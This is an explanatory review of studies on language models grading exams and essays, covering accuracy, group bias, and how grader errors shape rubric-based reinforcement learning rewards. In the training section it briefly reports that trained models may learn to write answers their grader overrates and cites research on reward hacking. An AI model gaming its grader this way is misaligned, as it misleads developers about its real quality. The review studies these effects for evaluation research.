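The harder the answers were, the more often the models marked those from every other category as "partially correct", which resembles the compression of essay marks towards the middle. They also marked many difficult partially correct answers as fully correct. Hard answers tended to be further in meaning from the reference answer and less like other students' answers, while length made little difference. None of these features predicted difficulty well, as the strongest correlation was −0.30. All 17 models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better on the same answers.

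### Passing uncertain answers to a person

If a school could tell which marks were likely to be wrong, it could send only those answers to a teacher. To try this, Deng and colleagues had Qwen mark every answer ten times. The most common mark stood if enough runs agreed, and otherwise the answer went to a human marker. The number of runs that had to agree ranged from six to all ten.

| | Two categories | Five categories |
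|---|---|---|
| Six of ten must agree: share passed on | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Six of ten must agree: accuracy on the rest | 77.4% | 59.3% |
| All ten must agree: share passed on | 14.4% | 46% |
| All ten must agree: accuracy on the rest | 81.1% | 64.1% |

The rule finds some doubtful marks but misses most of the errors. With two categories, moving from the loosest to the strictest setting sends another 12.6 per cent of answers to human markers, and the figures in the table imply that Qwen had marked only about 52 per cent of these correctly. But nearly one in five unanimous marks was wrong with two categories, and more than one in three with five. Even if the human markers never made a mistake, about 16 per cent of all answers would receive the wrong mark with two categories and 19 per cent with five.

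As with essays, repeated runs do not reveal the errors that a grader makes every time. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven models mark each answer five times, and all five marks agreed in 89.5 per cent of cases. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 was a better way to identify which marks to accept, and it took one run instead of five. For the four larger models on SciEntsBank, a school that required 90 per cent accuracy could have accepted an average of 31 per cent of the marks using stated confidence, but only 0.4 per cent using agreement between runs.

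Stated confidence is still a weak guide, because models report high confidence for nearly all answers. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues pooled stated confidence with a measure based on the probability of the model's chosen verdict, 86 per cent of the values were above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A school that referred only answers with a confidence below 0.5 to a teacher would therefore refer very few. It would need to choose the cut-off after checking the range of confidence values its own model gives.

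Human marks can improve the selection. In a companion paper, *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026), Cong, Hahn and colleagues combined several measures of a model's confidence with a measure of how ambiguous each answer was. They used software to group answers with similar meanings, and counted an answer as ambiguous if human markers had given different marks within its group. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two categories, accuracy was 70.4 per cent on all the answers, and about 90 per cent on those left after the method had passed on the least certain 40 per cent. The method first needed about 456 human-marked answers from the same set, so it suits large exams better than a single class. In *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), Raikote, Randl and colleagues also adjust a model's confidence before deciding what to pass on. QWK was 0.347 higher for the marks their system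 accepted than for those it rejected.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest a different rule, under which the model's very high and very low marks stand and a teacher marks everything in between. This would catch many errors, but the school would have to sort answers by the model's mark because it would not know the correct one. The teacher would never see a partly correct answer to which the model wrongly gave full marks, and the item-response study found that such errors are common among difficult answers.

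### Five parts of a proof

Valid proofs of the same result can differ in both argument and wording. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared OpenAI's o3-mini with teaching assistants on an undergraduate computer science course about economics and computing. They chose the hardest proof question from one assignment, which had five parts that built on one another, and randomly selected 30 students' submissions. One of three graduate assistants and one of three undergraduate assistants marked each submission. Two copies of o3-mini also marked it independently, and a third chose the better result.

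The markers graded solution quality and writing quality separately, choosing a level for each. In a sample rubric from the course, a fully correct solution earns 8 points, one with all the main ideas but "minor (but non-trivial) issues" earns 6.5, and one with significant partial progress earns 5. The table shows how often two markers chose the same level for solution quality.

| Part | Graduate and undergraduate assistants | Graduate assistants and model | Undergraduate assistants and model |
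|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| B | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| C | 73.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| D | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| E | 93.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All | 86.7% | 67.3% | 62.7% |

Agreement on writing quality was higher, at 95.3 per cent between the two groups of assistants and 82.0 per cent between the graduate assistants and the model.

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that the model agrees less with people on later parts, where a marker must decide how to treat earlier mistakes. That conclusion depends heavily on part E. The overall gap of 19.3 points (86.7 against 67.3 per cent) averages the gaps on the five parts, and part E contributes 12 of those points. On parts C and D, the graduate assistants agreed with the model almost as often as with the undergraduates.

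The result on part E is too large to attribute to chance, but a single kind of error by the model could explain it. If nearly every student earned full marks from the assistants and the model took off one level for the same omission each time, agreement would be very low. Mahinpei and colleagues report only agreement, not the marks themselves, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

They also read the submissions on which the markers disagreed. When two assistants disagreed, one had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistant did. The model also took off marks for skipped steps that the course allowed students to leave out. It sometimes penalised students whose approach differed from the instructor's solution, although it was told twice in the prompt that the two did not have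 to match.

The rubric's sample question shows how markers can disagree over a skipped step. A collector buys packs that each contain one random card out of n, and students must prove that the expected number of packs needed for a full set grows in proportion to n log n. When k cards are missing, the chance that the next pack contains a new one is k/n, so the expected wait is n/k packs. Adding up the waits gives n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). Suppose a student then states without proof that this sum grows like n log n. A marker who knows that the class has already proved this fact would give 8 points, but one who knows only the rubric could reasonably call the justification incomplete and give 6.5. The rubric asks for "an appropriate level of detail", which only someone who knows the course can judge.

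The model's strictness was more useful for feedback. Another 13 assistants ranked anonymous comments on the students' work. When both human markers had left comments, the model's came first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than either human marker's. Some of the assistants said its comments were too long when a solution was already correct.

The study covers one question in one course, and the staff chose o3-mini from the reasoning models available in spring 2025. Newer models may find more of the errors in a proof, but that alone would not enable them to identify which omissions graders in a particular course would excuse.

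### A strict and a liberal marking policy

An instructor can try to write such leniency into the prompt. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six newer models mark answers from about 28 students to a seven-question discrete mathematics exam. Their baseline policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. Their liberal policy allowed credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation, but barred the model from assuming reasoning that the student had not written down.

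The table compares the models' marks for the whole exam with the human marks.

| Model | Mean absolute error, baseline | Liberal | Correlation, baseline | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 12.7 | 8.0 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.5 | 8.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 14.7 | 11.8 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 16.0 | 11.3 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
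| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 13.8 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The liberal policy reduced the error for every model. For the ChatGPT and Claude models, the correlations hardly changed, so the policy seems mainly to have made these models grade less severely, much as the wording of the rubric did for Llama 70B on essays. Adding a constant to the baseline marks might have had much the same effect.

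Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranking of the students did change. Its correlation with the human marks rose from 0.24 to 0.77 on the first question but fell from 0.42 to 0.08 on the last. With 28 students, these correlations are very uncertain, and the drop in its correlation for the whole exam could be due to chance.

Even the best results were poor. Averaged over the seven questions, no model matched the human mark exactly more than 22 per cent of the time. The published errors imply that the students' totals spanned only about 30 points. If those totals followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, their standard deviation was about 7.5, which is also the RMSE that giving every student the class average would have produced. The lowest RMSE for any model and policy was 10.7. Some of that error may come from the human marks, since Sapkota and Murshed had no second set to check them against.

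They also added the liberal policy after noticing that the baseline was too harsh on this exam, then tested it on the same exam. The improvement shows that the prompt can correct marking that is known to be too harsh, but the liberal policy could make the marks worse if the human marker were stricter or the model were already lenient.

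## Essay length, language errors and the writer's background

When o3-mini marked mathematical proofs, it took off marks for omissions that the course's assistants let pass. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models are also stricter than people about spelling mistakes in essays, but more generous to essays that are short or undeveloped.

### Short essays and essays with mistakes

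Mathew and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and three generations of Llama. They used the ASAP dataset for 1,783 letters about computers to a newspaper and 1,569 stories about patience, and the DREsS dataset for 1,917 essays by learners of English. The main prompt contained the question, the rubric and the essay, but no marked examples.

Human raters agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.72 on both ASAP sets. No model's agreement with the human scores exceeded 0.30 on those sets, or 0.34 on DREsS. Correlations were higher, up to 0.57 for Llama 3 on the letters, so much of the shortfall came from severity and from how the models used the scale. Llama 3's marks for the letters differed from the human marks by an average of 1.25 points on a scale of 1 to 6. Telling the models the pupils' school year, which might have stopped them from applying an adult standard, changed QWK by at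 most 0.06 in 17 of 18 tests.

Mathew and colleagues then grouped the essays by human mark. The models tended to give weak essays higher marks than people did, and strong essays lower marks. The weak essays were mostly short. Every essay with full marks contained at least one mistake that checking software could detect, usually in spelling.

In one of the essays that caused the largest disagreements, a short one from DREsS, a student recommends exercise as a hobby because college students drink and eat badly. The human marker gave it 3 out of 15, and the models gave it between 4.5 and 7.5. In GPT-4.1's assessment, the essay answered the question, although its argument was underdeveloped. Another, a story about waiting patiently for a new dog, received 12 out of 12 from the human raters but 7 from each of GPT-4.1, Llama 3 and Llama 4. All three models gave it 1 out of 3 for conventions such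 as spelling and punctuation.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The first essay had the lowest possible human mark and the second had the highest, so a model could disagree only by marking the first higher or the second lower. Mathew and colleagues also used the same human marks to group the essays and to measure the disagreement, which exaggerates any compression in the models' marks. Four of the six models gave the weakest letters about the same marks as people did, rather than over-marking them.

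In the ASAP texts, software replaced names and other personal details with placeholders, and sometimes replaced parts of ordinary words too. In the dog story, a placeholder replaces the first letters of "can't". GPT-5 mini listed such placeholders among another pupil's errors, whereas the human raters presumably read the original essays. DREsS shows a similar pattern without placeholders, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

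Llama 70B's harsh marks for grammar on ELLIPSE fit the claim about language errors. A direct test would change the mistakes in an essay, keep its argument the same, and compare how much human and machine marks change. *Content vs. Form* (2026) produces suitable material by using language models to rewrite school essays in different styles while preserving their arguments. Without such a test, it is unclear whether people forgive mistakes in well-developed essays, and Mathew and colleagues say this cannot be determined from existing collections.

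### Do the comments explain the marks?

The models also wrote an explanation of each mark. Mathew and colleagues used software to find sentences about each criterion in these explanations and classify them as praise or criticism. On DREsS, the models gave more praise and less criticism to essays they marked higher. On the ASAP letters, this held for content, organisation and awareness of the audience, but the pattern was irregular for word choice, sentence fluency and conventions.

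Some of this consistency is to be expected, because the prompt specified that the mark should come before the explanation. The comments may therefore justify the mark without showing what led to it.

The researchers next trained a separate program to predict each model's marks from the amount of praise and criticism on each criterion. For the stories, criticism of conventions contributed most to the predictions for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4.1, praise for ideas contributed almost four times as much as criticism of conventions. The GPT-4.1 result fits poorly with the claim that models penalise small mistakes heavily.

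### A test for group bias

Groups of writers differ in how much they write and in the mistakes they make, so a grader that treats length or mistakes differently from human graders may also treat the groups differently. But a difference in average marks is not enough to show bias, because a grader that matched the human marks exactly would reproduce any gap in them. *Content vs. Form* found a gap of 0.67 points in human marks, on a scale of 1 to 6, between American pupils from different socioeconomic backgrounds.

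The test for bias compares the gap between a model's marks and human raters' marks for essays across groups of students.

| | Average human mark | Average model mark | Model minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4.2 | 3.2 | −1.0 |
| Group B | 3.5 | 2.8 | −0.7 |

The model scores group A 1.0 lower than the human raters do and group B 0.7 lower, and the test measures this 0.3 difference. The model might still look more even-handed, because its averages for the two groups differ by only 0.4, compared with 0.7 for the human raters. If the model's average for group B were 2.5, both groups would lose 1.0 and the test would find no bias, although the model's averages would then be 0.7 apart.

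Researchers usually divide the difference between a group's average machine and human marks by the standard deviation of the marks. *Predicting Evaluations of Essay by Computational Graph-Based Features* applies a common rule that flags a group for further checks if the result is more than 0.10 in either direction.

A difference can be flagged even when the model treats both groups the same way. A model that multiplied every human mark by 4/7 and then added 0.8 would produce the table exactly. It would compress the scale, but two essays with the same human mark would always get the same model mark, whichever group the writers belonged to. Group A would lose more marks only because it has more strong essays.

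Researchers can check whether a grader favours one group of writers by comparing essays with the same human mark, but random errors in those marks can create a false difference. Suppose the human marks have a reliability of 0.75 and group A has a higher average than group B. The best estimate of an essay's true score lies between its mark and its group's average, so an essay marked 4 has an estimated true score of 4.05 in group A and about 3.88 in group B. Even an error-free grader would therefore appear to favour group A by nearly 0.2 points.

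Many studies are also too small to detect bias. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of research on second-language tests, found nine studies that compared groups of learners, with a median of 34 people per group. A study with two groups of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.68 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, it would need about 1,570 people per group. A non-significant result from a small study is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

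### GPT-4o and Asian American students

In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o mark 13,121 argumentative essays from PERSUADE, a collection of American school essays. The Hechinger Report describes their results. GPT-4o used the same 1-to-6 scoring guide as the human raters and saw no marked examples. Neither GPT-4o nor the raters knew the students' race or ethnicity.

GPT-4o's marks averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the human raters. Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the human raters, a gap of about 1.1 points, while the gap for white, Black and Hispanic students was about 0.9 points each. Johnson and Zhang put the additional gap for Asian American students at roughly a quarter of a point. If the human marks have a standard deviation of about one point, as they do on ASAP 2.0, that is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

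Asian American students may have lost more marks than others under GPT-4o because it used a narrower range of scores. The human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave only three. Asian American students had the highest average mark from the human raters, 0.6 points above the overall average, but were only 0.4 points above it in GPT-4o's marks. A grader that shrank all differences between marks by a third would produce the same result without treating Asian American students differently.

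The other groups' results fit this explanation less well. In a comment under the article, a reader calculates that GPT-4o's marks were 73 per cent of the human marks for Black and Hispanic students and 77 per cent for white students. All three groups lost about 0.9 points, so these percentages imply human averages of about 3.3 for Black and Hispanic students and 3.9 for white students. Under the same compression, Black and Hispanic students should have lost about 0.2 points less than white students. The figures are rounded, so this is only a hint that GPT-4o may have marked Black and Hispanic students relatively harshly too.

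Other systems have not treated Asian students in the same way. A 2012 study cited by The Hechinger Report found that ETS's older e-rater engine tended to mark TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than human raters did. When Oketch and colleagues gave eight language models marked examples, seven showed little difference in error between Asian and non-Asian writers on arguments and letters. On commentaries and suggestions, differences by race or age reached 5 per cent for some models. The ETS study gave GPT-4o no examples, so examples might have reduced the difference there, but nobody tested this on the same essays.

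### Can a model tell who wrote an essay?

A model could treat demographic groups differently without being told which group a writer belongs to if it could infer this from the writing. Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, an older language model, to score essays and found that its internal representations contained information about the writers' demographic groups. This does not show that XLNet used the information when scoring.

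Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess the writer's gender, guess whether the writer was a native English speaker, and mark the essay. It could answer "uncertain" to either question about the writer.

GPT-4o guessed a gender for only 8 per cent of the essays, though 92 per cent of those guesses were right. It guessed a language background for almost every essay, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent. But 90 per cent of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have done better. GPT-4o beat that rule only on the topic of distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. Its guesses may still contain some information, because it could have identified many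 non-native writers correctly and still done worse than the rule by mislabelling even more native ones.

Gender explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's marking errors on every topic. Language background mattered more. Over all the essays, the average error for native and non-native writers differed by about 0.42 points where GPT-4o had predicted their background correctly, and by 0.08 where it had not. Yang and colleagues conclude that bias is stronger when the model correctly identifies the writer's background. They do not say whether a positive error means that GPT-4o marked too high or too low.

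That conclusion depends partly on combining the topics. Of the 561 non-native writers, 374 wrote about distance learning, where GPT-4o's average errors were unusually large. Within that topic, the difference was 0.24 points when GPT-4o had guessed correctly and 0.48 points in the opposite direction when it had not.

The difference also changed direction on three other topics, which suggests that the errors depend on how the English reads rather than on who wrote it. The non-native writers GPT-4o identifies correctly are mostly those whose English looks non-native. It misclassifies non-native writers who write like native speakers and native speakers whose English looks non-native. If GPT-4o marks non-native-looking English differently than people do, the difference between the groups will reverse when its guesses are wrong, even if the writer's background plays no part in its marking.

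### First languages in TOEFL essays

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model newer than GPT-4o, on 480 human-marked essays. The model then marked the 12,100 essays in TOEFL11, which were written in equal numbers by speakers of 11 first languages. The public collection gives only a low, medium or high band for each essay, although the original raters used a finer scale.

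Gemma's bands agreed with the human ones at a QWK of 0.70. Within each band, however, it gave higher marks to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale that runs up to 5, the difference was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band. Gemma rated 48 per cent of Japanese speakers' high-band essays as medium, compared with 14 per cent of German speakers'.

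Gemma marked Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. The two groups had written similar numbers of the training essays, 56 and 52, so the mix of languages in those essays does not explain the differences between language groups. Gayed suggests that Gemma may be biased, or that it may be detecting real differences in quality within the three broad bands.

The shares of essays in each band allow a rough estimate of the second effect. Human raters put 43 per cent of the European-language essays in the high band, compared with 22 per cent of the East Asian ones. If each group's marks follow a bell-shaped curve, the human marks in the medium band were about 0.09 points higher on average for the European essays than for the East Asian ones. Random errors in the human marks add to the difference, as in the example with groups A and B. If the human marks have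 a reliability of 0.8, an error-free grader would give these European essays about 0.17 points more. This is about half of the 0.33-point difference that Gayed found, so some of that difference may be bias.

An earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu, which Gayed summarises, also found the greatest leniency towards German speakers. Their version of GPT-3.5 marked German speakers' essays 0.29 standard deviations higher than human graders did. It was lenient towards French, Spanish and Chinese speakers too, but they had trained it on essays from the same four groups.

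### When the human marks are biased

All these comparisons assume that the human marks are fair, which they may not be. Suppose the raters in the four-cell example had marked group B 0.3 points too low. Group B's fair average would be 3.8, so the model would have marked both groups 1.0 point too low. The test would flag the model even though it had treated the groups equally, but a model that copied the raters' bias would pass. This risk is greatest when researchers train a grader on human marks.

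One way to avoid this problem is to give a model the same essay several times and change only what the prompt says about the writer. Any systematic change in the result must then come from the description, and the test needs no human marks. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism* describes an experiment of this kind, in which four models commented on 600 middle-school essays. The researchers submitted each essay once without a description of the writer and 12 more times with details such as race, gender or a learning disability. Essays attributed to Black students received more praise, and those attributed to Hispanic students received more corrections to their English.

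The experiment measured feedback rather than marks, and the models were not the newest. Education Week (2026) lists them as GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3. In another round, the researchers replaced the descriptions with names associated with particular genders or races. The same method would work for marks. A school can guard against this kind of bias by removing names and personal details before marking, but that would not remove any bias against the English of Korean or Japanese speakers, because the model would still see the essay's language.

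## Five graders used to train the same model

Some errors that matter a great deal in a school, such as grading too harshly, have little effect when the grader supplies the reward for training a language model, while others do more harm.

### From rubric to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

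reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with a dangerous excess of acid in his blood. Its rubric has seven criteria. The table uses three of them, with the researchers' weights for essential, important and optional criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
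|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why doctors correct the acidity only partly at first | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions that the blood result shows severe acidosis | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.3 ÷ 2.0 = 0.65 | 1.0 ÷ 2.0 = 0.50 |

The grader can also read the whole rubric and give one overall rating, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The two methods correspond to analytic and holistic scoring. The overall rating gave Gunjal and colleagues slightly better results, and they suggest that fixed weights are hard to set well.

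### Why severity and compression can cancel out

The studies in this section train the policy with a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) called group relative policy optimisation. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, usually eight or sixteen, and the grader scores them all. Each response then receives a credit:

credit = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

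Training makes responses with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the credit depends entirely on how a response compares with the others written for the same prompt. A response with a reward of 0.65 gets positive credit if the group averages 0.5 and negative credit if it averages 0.8.

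The grader's score for a response can be written as a + bt + e, where t is the true score, a is a constant offset (severity or leniency), b is a positive number that shrinks or stretches the gaps between responses, and e is an error specific to that response. Of these errors, only e can change the credit. Subtracting the group mean removes a. If e is zero for every response, the standard deviation of the scores is b times that of the true scores, so dividing by it removes b.

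Suppose four responses have true scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Grading error | Scores | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Every score 0.1 too low | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Every gap halved | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.3 added to the second response for its length | 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.65, 0.55, 0.11, 0.99 |

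The length bonus puts the second response above the third. Training reinforces a response it should have discouraged, and the two best responses get less credit than they should. A grader that always favours the longest response pushes the policy toward longer responses every time. A random extra 0.3 would go to different kinds of response in different groups and largely average out.

Pearson's correlation ignores offset and scale for the same reason, so the correlation between the grader's scores and the true scores within a group is the most relevant of the usual statistics. Grader A in the first section, which gave every essay one mark too few, would train a model just as well as the teacher would. The offset can also differ between prompts. A grader could be harsh on all responses about heart disease and generous on all those about skin conditions without affecting the credit.

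### When they do not cancel

Compression is harmless only if the scores contain no random error. Suppose each of the four scores has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The third response deserves positive credit but would get negative credit about 12 per cent of the time. If the grader halves the gaps between responses but its random errors stay the same size, that rises to 28 per cent. For the best response, the figure rises from almost zero to 4 per cent. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the general result that responses near the group average are the most likely to get credit of the wrong sign.

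Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because it enlarges small differences between scores whether they are real or random. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when rewards were noisy and close together. But the division also corrects for compressed scores, so without it, a grader that halves every gap between scores also halves the credit.

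A grader can also compress its scores on some criteria more than on others, a problem that *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines. Suppose a grader scores one criterion 0.95 when a response meets it and 0.05 when it doesn't, but scores a second, equally important criterion 0.6 and 0.4. A response that meets only the first criterion averages 0.675, and one that meets only the second averages 0.325, although they deserve the same reward.

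Severity matters again when the grader gives yes-or-no verdicts, because a stricter standard doesn't lower every response's score equally. If a grader is so strict that all eight responses fail every criterion, they all get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A grader so lenient that every response passes every criterion has the same effect because, as *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out, identical scores give no training signal however high they are.

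A badly written question can cause the same problem. In *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an automatic rewrite turned a vague question about safe testosterone levels into one about the limit in a particular medical guideline, and all four sampled responses failed all six criteria. A second rewrite described an Olympic powerlifter with an unusually high test result and asked for an assessment, and 10 of its 13 criteria separated the responses. Zhang and colleagues then kept only questions on which the policy's pass rate was between 20 and 50 per cent. Without this filter, the trained model's score on a test of difficult prompts fell from 76.5 to 69.7.

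Even when the question is well chosen, the responses are harder for the grader to compare than a class's essays, because one model wrote them all. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), differences between responses to the same prompt account for only about 9 to 20 per cent of the variance in rubric rewards. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which group-relative training ignores. As with the Italian projects, a narrow range of quality lowers correlations. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The grader's correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 over all responses but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, and the grader gave tied scores to 67 per cent of the pairs. A grader that looks adequate on a mixed set of answers may therefore be much worse at the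 comparisons that training requires.

### One model, five graders

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of grader matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model with four billion parameters, on medical and science questions collected by Gunjal and colleagues. Language models had written the rubrics, mostly with the help of reference answers. Liu and colleagues kept the rubrics and prompt wording the same and changed only the grader. Each grader read the criteria as a list without weights and gave one overall rating. Each training run lasted 100 steps and used 6,400 responses, eight for each prompt.

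The researchers tested the medical models on 3,931 English conversations from HealthBench, which has criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five training graders, marked the models' responses, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different company, later marked some of them again. The researchers tested the science models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. All results are percentages.

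| Grader used in training | HealthBench, marked by GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, marked by GLM | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7 | – | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | 29.0 | 37.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | – | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini combined | 36.4 | 35.5 | 39.3 |

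On HealthBench, the models trained with the best and worst single graders scored 4.3 points apart, slightly more than the 3.9 points that training with the worst grader added to the untrained model's score. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini ranked first, but when GLM marked the test, it scored three points lower and fell behind the model trained with DeepSeek. A model may learn to write answers that its grader scores highly, which would inflate its score when the same grader marks the test. The model trained with GPT-4o, a larger and more expensive grader that Liu and colleagues tried separately, dropped further, from 33.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked the test to 28.5 when GLM did.

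The science results are weaker evidence because the GPQA figures in the table come from one trained model per row, tested with the answer choices in ten different orders, and most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the main comparison, which averaged five training runs and used half the questions, scores for the single graders ranged from 34.5 to 40.6.

Training also made the medical responses much longer. On a subset of 1,000 conversations, Liu and colleagues cut responses off at about 4,000 characters. Only 4 per cent of the untrained model's responses reached this limit, compared with 16 per cent after training with Gemini as the grader, 43 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, 76 per cent with DeepSeek and 97 per cent with gpt-oss-120b. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 20.8 on this subset, below the untrained model's 26.6, although it had done well on the full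 test, where it could finish its responses.

A longer response can meet more criteria, so this growth doesn't prove that the graders overvalued length. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader and training included a length penalty, the resulting model's responses were less than half as long and scored 31.4 on the subset, up from 29.6. But the cut-off had damaged the longer responses, so the comparison favours the shorter ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly investigates how policies learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

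No grader improved the model on everything. On 132 HealthBench conversations about clear emergencies, all five models trained with a single grader and two models trained with combined graders scored one to six points below the untrained model.

In other experiments, the choice of grader had a smaller effect. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with each of three graders in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, and its average accuracy ranged only from 70.9 to 72.5 per cent. Their reward also depended on whether the final answer was correct, which limits how much a poor grader can harm training. Zhang and colleagues replaced their large grader with a 32-billion-parameter one and saw almost no change in the trained model.

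### Averaging, weighting and dropping

Liu and colleagues first averaged the ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek. The model trained on these averages scored 30.7 on HealthBench, between the 29.6 and 33.8 scored by the models trained with each grader alone. Averaging cannot remove errors that graders share, as the marks for the UK assignments also showed. It also gives more influence to the grader whose ratings vary more within a group, even if the other grader is better.

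Liu and colleagues then tried two other ways of combining graders. The first gives more weight to the more confident grader. Each grader assigns probabilities to the ratings from 1 to 5, which give an average rating and a variance, and the grader's weight is 1 ÷ (1 + variance). Suppose one grader assigns a probability of 1 to a rating of 4, while the other assigns 0.5 each to ratings of 2 and 4. The first has an average of 4 and a weight of 1, and the second has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 1.5 = 3.67, compared with a simple average of 3.5.

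The second method ignores responses on which the graders strongly disagree. If the two ratings differ by more than 30 per cent of the scale, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the program replaces that response's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group, which makes the response's credit zero.

| Graders and method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, simple average | 30.7 |
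| The same, dropping disputed responses | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, simple average, dropping disputed responses | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, dropping disputed responses | 36.4 |

Using both methods produced the best model. It scored 2.5 points higher than the model trained with the best single grader, or 2.3 points higher when GLM did the marking. Its grading fees were $4.46, about a quarter of the cost of training with GPT-4o. On GPQA, it scored 41.2 per cent, compared with 40.6 per cent for the model trained with the best single grader, a difference that could be due to chance.

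Dropping disputed responses had inconsistent effects in Liu and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it helps most. It added four points for one pair of graders. For the other pair, dropping disputed responses without confidence weights produced a worse model than training with either grader alone. When GPT-4o-mini supplied all the rewards and DeepSeek only identified disputed responses, the gain over GPT-4o-mini alone was 0.3 points.

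Some of these differences may be due to chance in training. Using the 1,000-conversation subset, Liu and colleagues varied how much disagreement they allowed between Gemini and DeepSeek. The score was 31.4 with nothing dropped, 27.3 when they dropped 2 per cent of responses, 33.0 at 5 per cent and 30.1 at 9 per cent. Dropping 2 per cent is unlikely to have lowered the score by four points if dropping 5 per cent raised it. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of conversations but not for variation between training runs, so a four-point gap between two graders is less certain than it looks.

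The rule for dropping responses also doesn't distinguish leniency from real disagreement. In further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, the rule dropped about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6 per cent of those dropped. If GPT-4o-mini rated every response 1.5 points higher than the DeepSeek model did, the rule would drop all of them, even though the two graders would agree perfectly on the order and the offset would cancel. Subtracting each grader's group average from its ratings before comparing the two sets would avoid this.

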